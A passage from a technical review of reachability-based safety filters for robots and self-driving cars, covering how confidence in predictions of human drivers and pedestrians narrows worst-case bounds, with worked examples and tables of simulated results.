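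Training for the game between two steered vehicles, with one variable bound, took 75 minutes on one graphics card, hardly longer than with a fixed bound. In a simulated test, the robot vehicle temporarily lost half its turning ability while encountering the other vehicle. It narrowly avoided a collision when its filter looked up the tube for the reduced ability, but crashed when the filter kept the old tube. Borquez and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the learned tubes.

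Kensuke Nakamura and Somil Bansal then used such a network to turn confidence in a driving model into a region to avoid, in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*. The neural predictor Trajectron++ gives a normal distribution for the other driver's acceleration and another for their turn rate, at each moment of the next three seconds. The robot divides the predicted variance $\sigma^2$ by its confidence $\beta$, which lies between 0.03 and 1, so low confidence widens the distribution. It then keeps only the central interval that contains a share $\gamma$ of the widened distribution. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and $\mu$ for the predicted mean, the interval is

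$$\mu \pm \Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\Big)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\beta}.$$

The ends of the interval become the human driver's action bounds, and the network returns the driver's forward reachable tube, meaning all the states the car could occupy at any time up to the horizon. The network has 14 inputs: time, the car's four state variables, its starting speed, and the upper and lower limits on both controls at the beginning and end of the horizon. A grid over 14 dimensions would be too large to compute, but a collision check using the trained network took 3.7 milliseconds on average.

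### How much the robot guards against

Nakamura and Bansal set $\gamma$ to 0.075. At full confidence, each interval contains only 7.5 percent of the predicted probability and extends less than a tenth of a standard deviation on either side of the mean. Even if the predictor were perfectly calibrated, the driver's real acceleration would fall outside the interval more than nine times in ten.

Lower confidence widens the interval by a factor of $1/\sqrt\beta$. The robot estimates the probability that $\beta$ is 1 rather than 0.03 and uses the probability-weighted average of the two values.

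| Belief that the predictor is reliable | $\beta$ used | Width relative to full confidence | Share of the original prediction in each interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 0.515 | 1.4 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.127 | 2.8 | 21% |
| 0% | 0.03 | 5.8 | 41% |

Most of the widening happens as confidence approaches zero. When the robot gives the predictor a 10 percent chance of being reliable, the interval is still less than half its maximum width. Even at zero confidence, each interval contains only 41 percent of the probability in the original prediction. If acceleration and turn rate vary independently, the driver has a 17 percent chance under that prediction of being inside both intervals at a given moment.

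Even with these low figures, a tube can cover much of the road where the car is likely to be, because it includes every path within the bounds, even that of a driver who holds the most extreme allowed action for the full three seconds. If the predicted acceleration has a standard deviation of 1 metre per second squared, and the driver's deviations are independent from one half-second to the next, they largely cancel out, and the car's position after three seconds has a standard deviation of 2.1 metres. At the lowest confidence, the edge of the interval is 0.54 metres per second squared from the mean. Holding that acceleration throughout moves the car 2.4 metres from its expected position. The tube extends that far in each direction, so it has a 75 percent chance of containing the car's position along the road.

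If the driver instead keeps to one deviation, nothing cancels out and the share stays at 41 percent. The same $\gamma$ therefore protects the robot much better against a driver who wavers than against one who steadily does something the predictor did not expect, and a U-turn is closer to the second case.

The accumulation of extreme actions also explains why the team needed such a small $\gamma$. They chose it so that the tubes resembled the spread of randomly sampled trajectories in the original work on Trajectron++. In their joint paper with Borquez, the robot guarded against 95 percent of a pedestrian's predicted headings. Using a $\gamma$ of 0.95 for the driver would make the intervals almost 21 times as wide as they are at 0.075. At the lowest confidence, a standard deviation of 0.9 metres per second squared would then push the interval to the physical limit of 10 that the team imposed.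 A driver who held that acceleration for three seconds would end up 45 metres from the expected position. A large $\gamma$ therefore returns the robot to the full worst case when it loses confidence, which never happens at 0.075.

### Two traffic scenes

Nakamura and Bansal tested the method on two scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded city driving. They picked rare manoeuvres that the predictor was likely to get wrong. One was the early start at a stop sign described above. (A figure caption puts the detection with confidence estimates at 37.3 metres before the stop line instead of 47.8, from which the car would have to brake at 5.9 metres per second squared instead of 4.6.)

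In the other scene, a car stopped in the right-hand lane begins a U-turn across the robot car's path. Trajectron++ predicts that the other car will stay still or creep forward, so the robot's confidence falls as soon as that car turns left. The robot is travelling at 21 metres per second and detects a possible collision 52.5 metres before the stop line, so it can stop at the line by braking at 4.2 metres per second squared. Without confidence estimates, it detects the danger two seconds later, 10.5 metres from the line. Full braking at 10 metres per second squared takes 22 metres, so the robot stops in the middle of the junction and the cars collide.

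The two seconds matter, but the team tuned the lowest value of $\beta$ by hand on these same two scenes. They did not measure how often the wider tubes would make the robot brake for drivers behaving normally.

The lowest $\beta$, $\beta_{\text{low}}$, also affects how soon the robot trusts the predictor again. When the driver's acceleration and turn rate both match the predicted means, the odds that the predictor is reliable rise by a factor of $1/\beta_{\text{low}}$, which is 33 when $\beta_{\text{low}}$ is 0.03 and 13 when it is 0.075. Consistent with this, the team found that higher values delayed the recovery, though confidence initially fell just as sharply for all of them.

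### Forward tubes need narrower bounds

Li and colleagues restricted the human's actions in a backward computation, which lets the robot react later. The belief-based and Trajectron++ methods use forward sets, which don't allow for later reactions. The choice between backward and forward computation changes how much the robot has to rely on its model.

Take again two vehicles that are 10 metres apart and not closing, where the robot can accelerate away at 8 metres per second squared. The robot wants to hold its speed for the next three seconds. A planner that must stay out of the human's forward set can accept this plan only if

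$$\tfrac12\, b \times 3^2 < 10, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b < 2.2 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

where $b$ is the most that the human can accelerate towards it. The backward computation counts the present state as safe for any $b$ up to 8, because the robot could still get away later. If real drivers sometimes accelerate at 4 metres per second squared, the backward method can include that action and still let the robot proceed, while the forward method has to exclude it or reject the plan.

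Forward sets therefore give designers a reason to choose tight bounds that real people will often break. Nakamura and Bansal acknowledge that a high $\gamma$ could make their robot too conservative because forward tubes don't account for its reactions. A lower dimension does not explain why they chose forward tubes, because the five-variable model of two cars that Li and colleagues used would need no more inputs than the forward tube, even with the same eight control limits added.

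### Storing tubes or recomputing them

Storing precomputed tubes is simple and fast, but the robot has to round its estimate up to the next stored limit. In the braking example, with a closing speed of 10 metres per second, suppose the robot has stored tubes for human limits of 4 and 6 metres per second squared and now estimates a limit of 4.5. The correct unsafe gap is 14.3 metres, but the robot must use the 25 metres stored for 6. Storing more tubes reduces this excess, but the number needed multiplies with each additional bound that can vary.

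A parameter-conditioned network removes the rounding but introduces approximation errors. Derajić limits their effect by having the network learn only a correction to the present distance $l$, which is computed directly. The value function can never exceed $l$, so the network outputs a non-negative number that the robot subtracts from $l$. Even when the network errs, it cannot classify a state inside a detected obstacle as safe. It can still misestimate how far the unsafe set extends beyond the obstacle, which depends on the human's action bounds.

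Recomputing the tube from scratch avoids both problems if the solver is fast enough. Derajić says this takes too much computation to do for every newly observed environment. Weekly and Bayen argue that this is no longer true for small problems. They report that the Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough to put on a robot, solved the three-dimensional pursuit game 35 times a second with 51 grid points per axis, and a four-dimensional game 19 times a second with 31. A robot could give the solver new bounds on human actions each time.

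The solver handles at most four dimensions, so it still can't solve the five-variable model of two cars. It can handle a pedestrian who is assumed to change velocity instantly, because that model has only three variables, two for the person's position relative to the robot and one for the robot's speed. Weekly and Bayen have not yet tried the solver as a safety filter. In their closed-loop test, six simulated quadcopters flew to wildfires in shifting wind, and they list a comparison with stored and learned tubes as future work.

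### When the bounds change after the look-up

However quickly a robot updates its tube, it computes each one as if the current bounds will hold until the horizon ends. In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) measured how badly this assumption can fail, using wind in place of a person. A simulated drone flew between buildings where the wind grew stronger towards the ground. The drone measured the wind four times a second and adjusted its controls forty times a second. They ran 50 flights with each of five safety filters.

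| Safety filter | Flights with a safety violation | Mean closest distance to goals |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case wind everywhere, grid | 0% | 1.95 |
| Switches to the tube for the current wind, grid | 96% | 1.09 |
| Switches to the tube for the current wind, learned | 90% | 1.19 |
| Allows for rising wind, grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| Allows for rising wind, learned | 34% | 1.02 |

The worst-case filter was safe but often kept the drone from leaving its starting area. Switching between tubes as the measured wind changed let the drone fly, but nearly every flight failed. High up, where the wind was weak, the filter used a small unsafe set and allowed the drone to descend. By the time the drone measured the stronger wind lower down, it could no longer recover.

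Tonkens and colleagues fixed this by computing value functions for a disturbance bound that grows with time. The robot starts from the wind it measures now and assumes the bound will keep rising at the fastest rate it has recently observed, until it reaches the known maximum. Before the bound reaches that maximum, the robot must be able to get to a region that is safe in the strongest wind, such as the open air above the buildings. On small real drones with artificial disturbances, the learned version completed all five flights safely, while switching tubes led to crashes in four of five flights.

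The table also shows that replacing the tube computed on a grid with one learned by a neural network raised the failure rate from 2 to 34 percent. Many of the failures happened outside the windy areas, and the team attributed most of them to errors in the learned value function.

The same idea applies to the speed game. Suppose the robot currently assumes the person moves at no more than 0.5 metres per second, but their true maximum is 1 metre per second. Over two seconds, the unsafe radius is 0.65 metres if the assumed limit stays fixed and 1.65 metres in the full worst case. If the limit rises steadily to the true maximum over the two seconds, the radius is 1.15 metres.

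Physics supports such a growth rate for wind, because air speed changes gradually from place to place and the drone can travel only so fast. Nothing comparable limits how quickly a model of a person can fail. A pedestrian who steps around a spill can become unpredictable within a single step, so a robot that allowed only for gradual change could still fail to anticipate the movement.

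## What changes when the model lets the person respond to the robot?

Most of the models described so far predict a person as if the robot were not there. In a merge, this makes a courteous driver look unpredictable. Suppose a robot car begins to merge in front of a human driver, who brakes to let it in. A model that scores only the driver's progress rates braking as a poor choice. The robot's confidence in this model falls, the bounds on the driver's actions widen and the unsafe set grows, so the safety filter may abort the merge while the driver is making room.

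One braking action can be enough to make $\beta = 3$ unlikely. Suppose holding speed scores 0, braking and accelerating each score −1, and $\beta$ is either 0 or 3, with equal probability at first. When the driver brakes, the probability of $\beta = 3$ drops from 0.5 to 0.12.

### Leaders and followers

When a model includes the driver's response, each driver's best move depends on what the other is about to do. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) avoids this circularity with a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player, the leader, commits to a plan, and the other, the follower, sees the plan and chooses the best response to it.

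Tian and colleagues used this game to narrow the human's action bounds. They gave the human driver a reward $R_H$ for travelling near the speed limit, moving smoothly, keeping to a reference path, making progress and avoiding a collision, and they learned the weights from recorded driving. Let $\mathbf u_H$ and $\mathbf u_R$ be the two cars' controls over the next two seconds. A human follower then chooses according to

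$$P(\mathbf u_H \mid x, \mathbf u_R;\beta) \propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\mathbf u_H,\mathbf u_R)},$$

and a human leader according to

$$P(\mathbf u_H \mid x;\beta) \propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\mathbf u_H,\mathbf u_R^*(\mathbf u_H))},$$

where $\mathbf u_R^*(\mathbf u_H)$ is the robot's best response to the human's plan. The follower takes the robot's plan as given, while the leader counts on the robot to adapt.

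The robot does not know which role the driver has taken, so it estimates the role and $\beta$ together with the usual Bayesian update. In the merging example, a follower facing a robot that is already moving over might score braking at 0, holding speed at −2 and accelerating at −3. A leader expects the robot to give way, so holding speed scores 0 and the other two actions score −1, the same scores as in the model that ignores the robot. The table gives the probability of $\beta = 3$ after one action, starting from a prior of 0.5.

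| Driver's action | Model ignores the robot | Driver always follows | Driver may lead or follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Holds speed | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Accelerates | 0.12 | below 0.01 | 0.06 |

When the model allows for both roles, the robot stays fairly confident in it whether the driver yields or insists on going first. Its confidence drops sharply only if the driver accelerates, which fits neither role.

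The leader model takes a lot of computation to evaluate, because the robot must work out its own best response to every plan the human might choose. A 2025 survey, *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, also notes the complexity of these nested optimisations. Tian and colleagues kept the calculation manageable by using a finite sample of human trajectories and only three values of $\beta$ (0.1, 1 and 20).

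### From likely trajectories to a tube

The robot averages the predictions for both roles and all three values of $\beta$, weighting each by its current belief. It then discards every human trajectory with a probability of 0.001 or less. It takes the lowest and highest acceleration and turn rate that occur at any moment in the remaining trajectories. These four numbers become the restricted action bounds $\hat U_H$ for the whole two-second horizon, and the robot looks up the matching tube in a precomputed bank.

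The human is still an adversary within those bounds. The Stackelberg game, in which each driver has their own aims, only determines which human actions the robot guards against. The tube comes from the same zero-sum game as before, with $\hat U_H$ in place of $U_H$.

In the earlier braking example, the unsafe gap was 25 metres when the human could accelerate towards the robot at 6 metres per second squared. If the likely trajectories instead all have the human braking at 1 to 3 metres per second squared, the worst-case human brakes at only 1 metre per second squared, and the unsafe gap is 5.6 metres.

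Taking the extremes over whole trajectories adds some caution. If a driver is likely to brake for a second and then speed up again, the range includes both actions, so the worst-case human may speed up from the start. Tian and colleagues mention that the bounds could instead vary over the two seconds, but this would take more computation.

When the driver fits neither role, the belief shifts to $\beta = 0.1$ and the sampled trajectories become almost equally likely. This is meant to restore the full worst case, but it does so only if the sample is small enough and includes the most extreme accelerations and turns the car can make. With more than a thousand equally likely trajectories, each one's probability would fall below the cut-off of 0.001, and the bounds cannot extend beyond the sampled trajectories.

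### Simulated merges and lane changes

Tian and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a roundabout and a highway lane change. One type of driver followed the Stackelberg model exactly, a second followed it with errors, and a third ignored it and kept constant controls, as a distracted driver might. The robot's planner always assumed that the human would follow, so it made some mistakes for the filter to correct. They ran each combination for 20 interactions and found these average numbers of time steps under override.

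| Scenario | Simulated driver | Full tube | Restricted tube | Gain in robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.8% |
| Roundabout | Noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.3% |
| Roundabout | Unmodelled | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Highway | Modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.3% |
| Highway | Noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.8% |
| Highway | Unmodelled | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

Neither tube led to a collision. For the modelled driver in the roundabout, the restricted tube cut overrides by 80 percent. For the unmodelled driver, it cut them by only 1 percent, because the robot detected the poor fit and returned almost to the full tube.

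Two more roundabout tests each removed one part of the method. When the robot inferred the driver's role but not its own confidence in the model, it collided with the unmodelled driver in 25 percent of runs. The filter was active for only 11.3 time steps because the robot kept using bounds that did not contain the driver's actions. When the robot estimated its confidence in a model where the driver ignores the robot, there were no collisions, but even with the modelled driver the filter was active for 24.7 time steps, no better than the 23.3 with the full tube. This confirms that a cooperative driver can look like a prediction error.

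The comparison between versions is more convincing than the absence of collisions, because twenty runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 percent. The gains are also largest in the easiest case, where the simulated driver follows the model the robot uses to predict them. The unmodelled driver is a useful check, but holding the controls constant is only one of many ways to depart from a model. A driver who brakes, appears to yield and then changes their mind would be a harder test.

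All the interactions involved two cars. *Maximizing Road Capacity* likewise has each autonomous car consider its influence on a single human driver and treat everyone else's actions as fixed. But on a busy road, a driver who brakes for the robot may have to account for a car close behind.

### Two hundred recorded encounters

Tian and colleagues replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of human-driven cars to see how the tubes compare with ordinary driving. They labelled one car in each pair the robot and checked whether the pair entered each unsafe set. They also computed a *least conservative tube* with hindsight, by setting the human's bounds to the lowest and highest controls the driver used over the next two seconds.

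Compared with the full tube, the restricted tube was much closer in size to the least conservative one, and drivers entered it in fewer encounters. But some real drivers entered even the least conservative tube. So knowing the exact range of someone's future actions is not enough to make a worst-case filter as permissive as a human driver.

Part of the reason is that the bounds discard timing. Suppose a driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared for one second and then accelerates at the same rate for another. After two seconds, the car is 2 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed. The least conservative tube also covers a driver who accelerates at that rate for both seconds, which would put the car 4 metres ahead. The tube therefore includes a position 6 metres ahead of the real one, although its bounds contain only controls that the driver used.

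The replay cannot show whether the restricted tube would have prevented a crash, because the recorded cars could not react to the filter and each replay stopped once the pair entered the tube. Tian and colleagues were reassured that the restricted tube was, on average, larger than the least conservative one. But it could still have been smaller at some moments, and in their simulation without confidence estimates, a tube smaller than the least conservative one led to a collision.

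### Whether real drivers play the game

A Stackelberg model can reproduce some features of traffic without predicting individual drivers well. Yoo and Langari (2020) found in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* that the proportions of crashes and near crashes in their version varied with inattention much as they do among human drivers. They acknowledged that this qualitative match was not a true quantitative validation.

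In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested the model on people. A simulated autonomous car chose its actions as the leader and earned a reward for slowing the human down. Forty-five participants made choices online and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each met the car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

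People yielded at first, as the model predicts, but less often as they learned what the car would do. By the last encounters, the online participants passed it significantly more often overall. At the roundabout they had rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they believed they had right of way. The ten drivers made more progress by the end in all three settings. They had practised beforehand so that growing skill would not distort the results.

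The same thing happened in a later study of 20 drivers (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025, *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*). Each driver encountered each of three controllers 60 times. The leader–follower controller lost its influence, with or without random noise added to its actions. The third controller modeled how people respond as a hidden state that changes with experience, and it still slowed drivers or crossed ahead of them at the end.

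These results suggest that a safety filter should estimate the driver's role anew in each encounter. If a robot's initial estimate is that drivers will follow, based on how they used to behave, its bounds will be too narrow for drivers who have learned to go first. None of the participants faced a reachability filter, so the studies test only the human model in Tian and colleagues' method, not the whole method.

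### A planner that anticipates its own filter

Besides narrowing the bounds, another way to reduce overrides is to have the planner learn to avoid situations in which the filter is likely to intervene. *SHARP* (Shielding-Aware Robust Planning; Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) changed only the planner and kept a filter that guards against every possible human action.

An ordinary planner chooses the path with the lowest expected cost, assuming the robot will follow it. SHARP predicts when the filter would reject the planner's proposed control and counts the cost of the emergency manoeuvre instead. Suppose overtaking now has a cost of 10, plus another 40 if the filter intervenes, and waiting has a cost of 14. If the filter has a 20 percent chance of intervening, the expected cost of overtaking is 18, so the robot should wait. If the other driver's behaviour lowers that chance to 5 percent, the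 expected cost falls to 12 and the robot should overtake.

The full calculation also has to predict how the robot's belief about the driver will change, which is too slow to do exactly. SHARP therefore examines a tree of representative futures with at most 70 nodes, and takes about 60 milliseconds to choose an action. These approximations affect efficiency more than safety, because the real filter still checks every control before the robot uses it.

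Hu and colleagues simulated an overtaking manoeuvre and a junction, each with 50 recorded human trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The comparison planner used the same filter and human predictions and avoided collisions, but it did not anticipate the filter's overrides. SHARP performed at least 16 percent better on average. Like the earlier motorway simulations, this suggests that some of the apparent conservatism of worst-case filters comes from planners that repeatedly trigger them.

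SHARP's human model leaves out the robot to save computation, so a driver who reacts to the robot lowers the inferred $\beta$, as in the merging example. The lower $\beta$ makes the planner more cautious but does not change the unsafe set, because the filter does not use $\beta$. In 50 further simulations with drivers who reacted to the robot, SHARP still outperformed the comparison planner.

Later planners added people's reactions to the robot. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) models a driver who may be attentive or distracted, cooperative or not. The planner can make a small move partly to find out which, but only as far as the information is worth it. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) combined this probing with planning that accounts for the filter. *Safety with Agency*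 (2025) described such filter-aware planning as a popular approach.

Planners can also learn to work with a filter by training with it on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) proves that when two robots with opposed goals, such as racing cars, each have a perfect filter, any equilibrium of the filtered game, where neither robot can gain by changing only its own strategy, is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe strategies. This holds because a perfect filter leaves safe actions alone, so any safe improvement available without the filter is still available with it. The theorem requires both players to care about safety, which a robot cannot assume of a pedestrian.

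### Influencing people without relying on them completely

If people respond to a robot's actions, the robot can choose actions partly to influence what people do. A car can edge into a lane to open a gap, and a robot arm can reach for one object so that a person takes another. This is risky because the most influential actions often leave the robot no safe way out if the person does not respond.

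Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, developed SLIDE, a method that lets a robot influence a person only while the robot still has a safe way out. A neural network predicts the human's movements for each plan the robot might follow. SLIDE discards the unlikely movements and uses the minimum and maximum controls from the rest to bound the human's controls, much as Tian and colleagues did. The bounds therefore depend on the robot's plan, but SLIDE still treats the human as an adversary within them. The robot must reach a goal as well as avoid a collision, which makes this a *reach-avoid* game.

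The state includes the robot's belief about the human, an idea that *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) develops further. The game has 39 dimensions, far too many to solve on a grid, so Pandya and colleagues approximated the solution with reinforcement learning. This took 61 hours, compared with 5 for a version that assumes a worst-case human.

In the simulation, a robot arm and a human arm reached for two mugs and two bottles on a table. The simulated human preferred to reach for a different type of object from the robot and would switch if both seemed to be reaching for the same type. Each row of the results table covers 1,000 trials.

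| Controller | Simulated human | Collisions | Mean time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | Adapts to the robot | 28.5% | 3.5 s |
| Worst-case human | Adapts to the robot | 1.4% | 2.6 s |
| Predictions that ignore the robot's plan | Adapts to the robot | 1.5% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | Adapts to the robot | 1.9% | 1.9 s |
| SLIDE | Never changes object | 1.8% | 2.0 s |
| SLIDE | Goes for the robot's object | 3.8% | 1.9 s |

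SLIDE was 27 percent faster than the worst-case controller. It had 19 collisions and the worst-case controller had 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. SLIDE's collisions doubled to 38 when the human deliberately went for the robot's object, and that increase probably was not due to chance. Even the worst-case controller collided because its value function was learned.

Predictions that took the robot's plan into account gave bounds with an average range of about 8 for each control, out of a possible 20, compared with 12.5 for predictions that ignored the plan. Around the moments when the human changed goals because of the robot, the difference was much smaller, about 13 against 14. Most of the narrowing therefore came when the robot was not changing the human's goal, so some of the gain that seems to come from the robot's influence may come from better prediction at these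 other times.

SLIDE has no equivalent of $\beta$ for detecting when the human stops behaving as expected. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the worst-case controller when predictions become poor, which would add the safeguard that Tian and colleagues found essential. Pandya's doctoral thesis, *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), leaves repeated encounters to future work. Participants in the driving studies adapted quickly, so good results from single encounters may not hold up in repeated ones.

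### Who has to give way

A robot that counts on people to yield saves time partly at their expense. Sagheb and colleagues wrote in 2022 that in the Stackelberg model of merging, the human sacrifices speed to prevent a collision. In their 2025 paper, they warned that unregulated influence will harm the people nearby, and that cars that repeatedly cut in may make drivers more aggressive. Participants found the controller that kept its influence longest the hardest to predict, and felt they had to change their own behaviour more with it than with the other two.

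People can also exploit a robot that always defers to them. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) considers two cars that meet at a one-lane bridge. If the autonomous car always avoids conflict, a human driver can force it to back off the bridge even when it has right of way.

For a safety filter, the division of responsibility depends on which actions the bounds exclude. In the braking example, a filter whose bounds assume the other driver will brake at 1 metre per second squared or more treats a gap of 6 metres as safe. If that driver holds speed instead, the robot needs 6.25 metres and the cars collide, although the driver did nothing hostile. A designer could prevent this by always keeping the option of carrying on unchanged within the bounds. Here that would add only 0.7 metres to the unsafe gap, and ruling out a driver who accelerates at the robot would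 still shorten the gap by nearly 19 metres.

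## What is still guaranteed when the bounds depend on past behaviour?

A filter that uses restricted action bounds still solves a worst-case game, so it still comes with a guarantee, but a weaker one. Let $\hat V$ be the value function for the restricted bounds $\hat U_H$. If $\hat V(x,-T) > 0$, the robot can avoid a collision for the whole horizon, provided that

$$u_H(s) \in \hat U_H \quad \text{for every } s \in [-T, 0].$$

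The original guarantee also required the person's actions to stay within the assumed bounds, but those were the full bounds $U_H$, which a person on foot or in a vehicle could not physically exceed. With the narrower bounds, the person can still take actions that the robot has ruled out, so nothing enforces the condition.

If the robot knew the probability $\alpha$ that the person would leave the restricted bounds at some point during the horizon, the probability of a collision would be at most $\alpha$. The true probability would probably be lower, since most people who leave the bounds are not trying to hit the robot. But $\alpha$ can be much larger than the chance of leaving at any one step. If the person has a 1 percent chance of leaving the bounds at each of 20 independent steps, $\alpha$ is about 18 percent.

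When the value function has stopped changing with the horizon, the bounds only have to be right at the edge of the region the robot is trying to stay in. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) proves this for robots that learn to control themselves in the presence of unknown forces such as wind. The state can leave the region only by crossing its edge, where the robot is already using its best avoiding action. A driver who accelerates hard while far away therefore does not break the guarantee, as long as the driver is back within the bounds by the time the margin is nearly gone.

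### A driver who stops being gentle

The two vehicles from the braking example are now 10 metres apart and closing at 10 metres per second. The robot can accelerate away at 8 metres per second squared. The driver has driven gently so far, so the robot assumes they will accelerate towards it at no more than 1 metre per second squared. Any gap below $10^2/(2 \times 7) = 7.1$ metres is therefore unsafe. The current gap is larger, so the filter does not override the planner.

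The driver now accelerates at 6 metres per second squared, for which the unsafe gap is 25 metres. Even if the robot reacts instantly with full braking, the gap after $s$ seconds is

$$g(s) = 10 - 10s + s^2,$$

which reaches zero after 1.13 seconds. The vehicles collide at 7.7 metres per second. From this state the robot could have coped with a steady acceleration of just under 3 metres per second squared, but no more.

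The outcome also depends on what the robot was doing when the driver's behaviour changed. Suppose the robot had already begun full braking at 10 metres, for some other reason, while the driver was still accelerating at 1 metre per second squared.

| Driver switches to 6 m/s² after | Gap at that moment | Closing speed | Unsafe gap for 6 m/s² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m | 10 m/s | 25 m | Collision at 7.7 m/s |
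| 0.4 s | 6.6 m | 7.2 m/s | 13 m | Collision at 5.1 m/s |
| 0.8 s | 4.2 m | 4.4 m/s | 4.8 m | Collision at 1.5 m/s |
| 0.9 s | 3.8 m | 3.7 m/s | 3.4 m | No collision |

Early braking would thus have limited the danger to the first 0.86 seconds. A least restrictive filter loses this protection because it doesn't brake until the gap is down to 7.1 metres. After that, a switch at any time before the gap stops shrinking leads to a collision.

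### Why an unannounced switch brings back the worst case

The same thing happens in any game of this kind. If the human keeps to $\hat U_H$ at first but may switch to the full bounds $U_H$ at any moment without notice, the states from which the human can force a collision are exactly those in the original worst-case tube.

The tube for the switching human cannot be larger than the original one, because every action this human takes lies within $U_H$. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues prove the corresponding result that if a robot can stay in a region indefinitely under wide bounds, it can also do so under narrower ones.

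The tube cannot be smaller either. From any state in the original tube, the human can switch immediately and then force a collision as in the original game. The two tubes are therefore identical, no matter how gently the human has behaved or how narrow $\hat U_H$ is.

In the example, narrowing the driver's limit from 6 to 1 metre per second squared reclassifies every gap between 7.1 and 25 metres as safe. That classification assumes that the driver will not change behaviour while the robot is in the gap. Li and colleagues state this assumption openly, arguing that a car turning left is unlikely to turn right suddenly. This is a reasonable description of traffic, but a safety proof that relies on it doesn't cover cases where the driver suddenly turns right.

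The argument depends on the switch coming without notice. If the driver had to signal the change 0.86 seconds in advance, the robot could start braking at 10 metres and just escape, as the table shows. A limit on how fast the human's actions can change would also help. The 2017 framework of Fisac and colleagues includes a result of this type. If the disturbance is inside its bounds now, it will stay inside them for at least

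$$\Delta t = \frac{\text{distance from the disturbance to the edge of its bounds}}{\text{fastest rate at which that distance can shrink}}.$$

Wind changes at a finite rate, as in the earlier drone flights. Suppose a driver is holding a steady speed, their acceleration is assumed to stay within 1 metre per second squared, and they can change it by at most 6 metres per second squared each second. The robot can then rely on the assumed limit for a sixth of a second, because the driver needs at least that long to reach it. If the driver can change acceleration instantly, the robot cannot rely on the limit at all.

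### How long a change can go unnoticed

A real robot also has to detect that the person's behaviour has changed. Bansal and colleagues used reachability to calculate how long a related inference takes. Their simulated person either walks straight ahead, with small variations in heading, or picks directions at random. The robot initially gives straight walking a 10 percent probability, and raising that to 90 percent takes 3.2 seconds at best and 11.2 seconds at worst.

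In the best case the person walks perfectly straight. In the worst case they keep to the most ambiguous heading that still counts as likely for a straight walker. The continuous belief update introduced earlier explains most of the difference. If the robot observes the person $\kappa$ times a second, and each observation is $L$ times as likely for a straight walker as for a random one, the time needed is

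$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\ln 9 + \frac{\ln 81}{L-1}\right).$$

Walking perfectly straight gives $L \approx 25$ and a time of $2.4/\kappa$. A heading just inside the cut-off gives $L \approx 1.9$ and $7.2/\kappa$, three times as long. (Bansal and colleagues put that heading at 15 degrees off straight, but their stated figures imply 13.)

These times measure how long the robot has to stay cautious while it gains confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the robot guard against both kinds of walker until the worst-case time has passed, and afterwards only against motions it believes are likely. A delay in gaining confidence makes the robot slower but not less safe. The calculation assumes that the person doesn't change type, so it offers no protection against someone who walks straight for 12 seconds and then lunges.

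A delay in *losing* confidence is dangerous because the robot keeps using bounds that no longer fit. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated how quickly the robot can lose confidence. As in the belief-based forward sets, the robot's belief is part of the state, and the person's movements change it. Reachability then gives the shortest or longest time in which some sequence of movements can bring the belief to a chosen level.

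In one example, a robot expects a pedestrian in a bookshop to walk to the door. It observes the person every 0.45 seconds and starts out undecided about whether its model fits. To become 90 percent sure that the model doesn't fit, the robot needs between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, or about two to six observations, depending on where the person starts. It takes longer in a cramped corner, where every free direction could be part of a route to the door, than in the open space near the door, where a step away from the door clearly contradicts the model.

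These are the best cases, in which the person's movements give the strongest possible evidence that the model is wrong. Recognizing the error takes longer when trust in the model starts higher, as in the earlier example of 20 predictable steps. The delay has no useful upper limit, because a person can do exactly what the model predicts until the moment they lunge.

### Committing to one prediction too early

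The same team tested what happens when a robot stops guarding against one possibility too soon. A simulated robot car had to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver, who would either go straight or turn left. One planner guarded against both manoeuvres throughout. The others guarded against both only until a set time, then against just one. That time was either a fixed 0.33 seconds or the worst-case recognition time from the team's method.

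| Planner | Initial belief about the driver | Mean distance left to goal | Mean closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both throughout | Not used | 6.9 m | 0.73 m |
| Commits after 0.33 s | Correct | 5.1 m | 0.19 m |
| Commits after 0.33 s | Undecided | 6.1 m | −0.76 m |
| Commits after 0.33 s | Wrong | 5.1 m | −1.55 m |
| Commits at computed time | Correct | 2.3 m | 0.58 m |
| Commits at computed time | Undecided | 3.4 m | 0.55 m |
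| Commits at computed time | Wrong | 5.3 m | 0.54 m |

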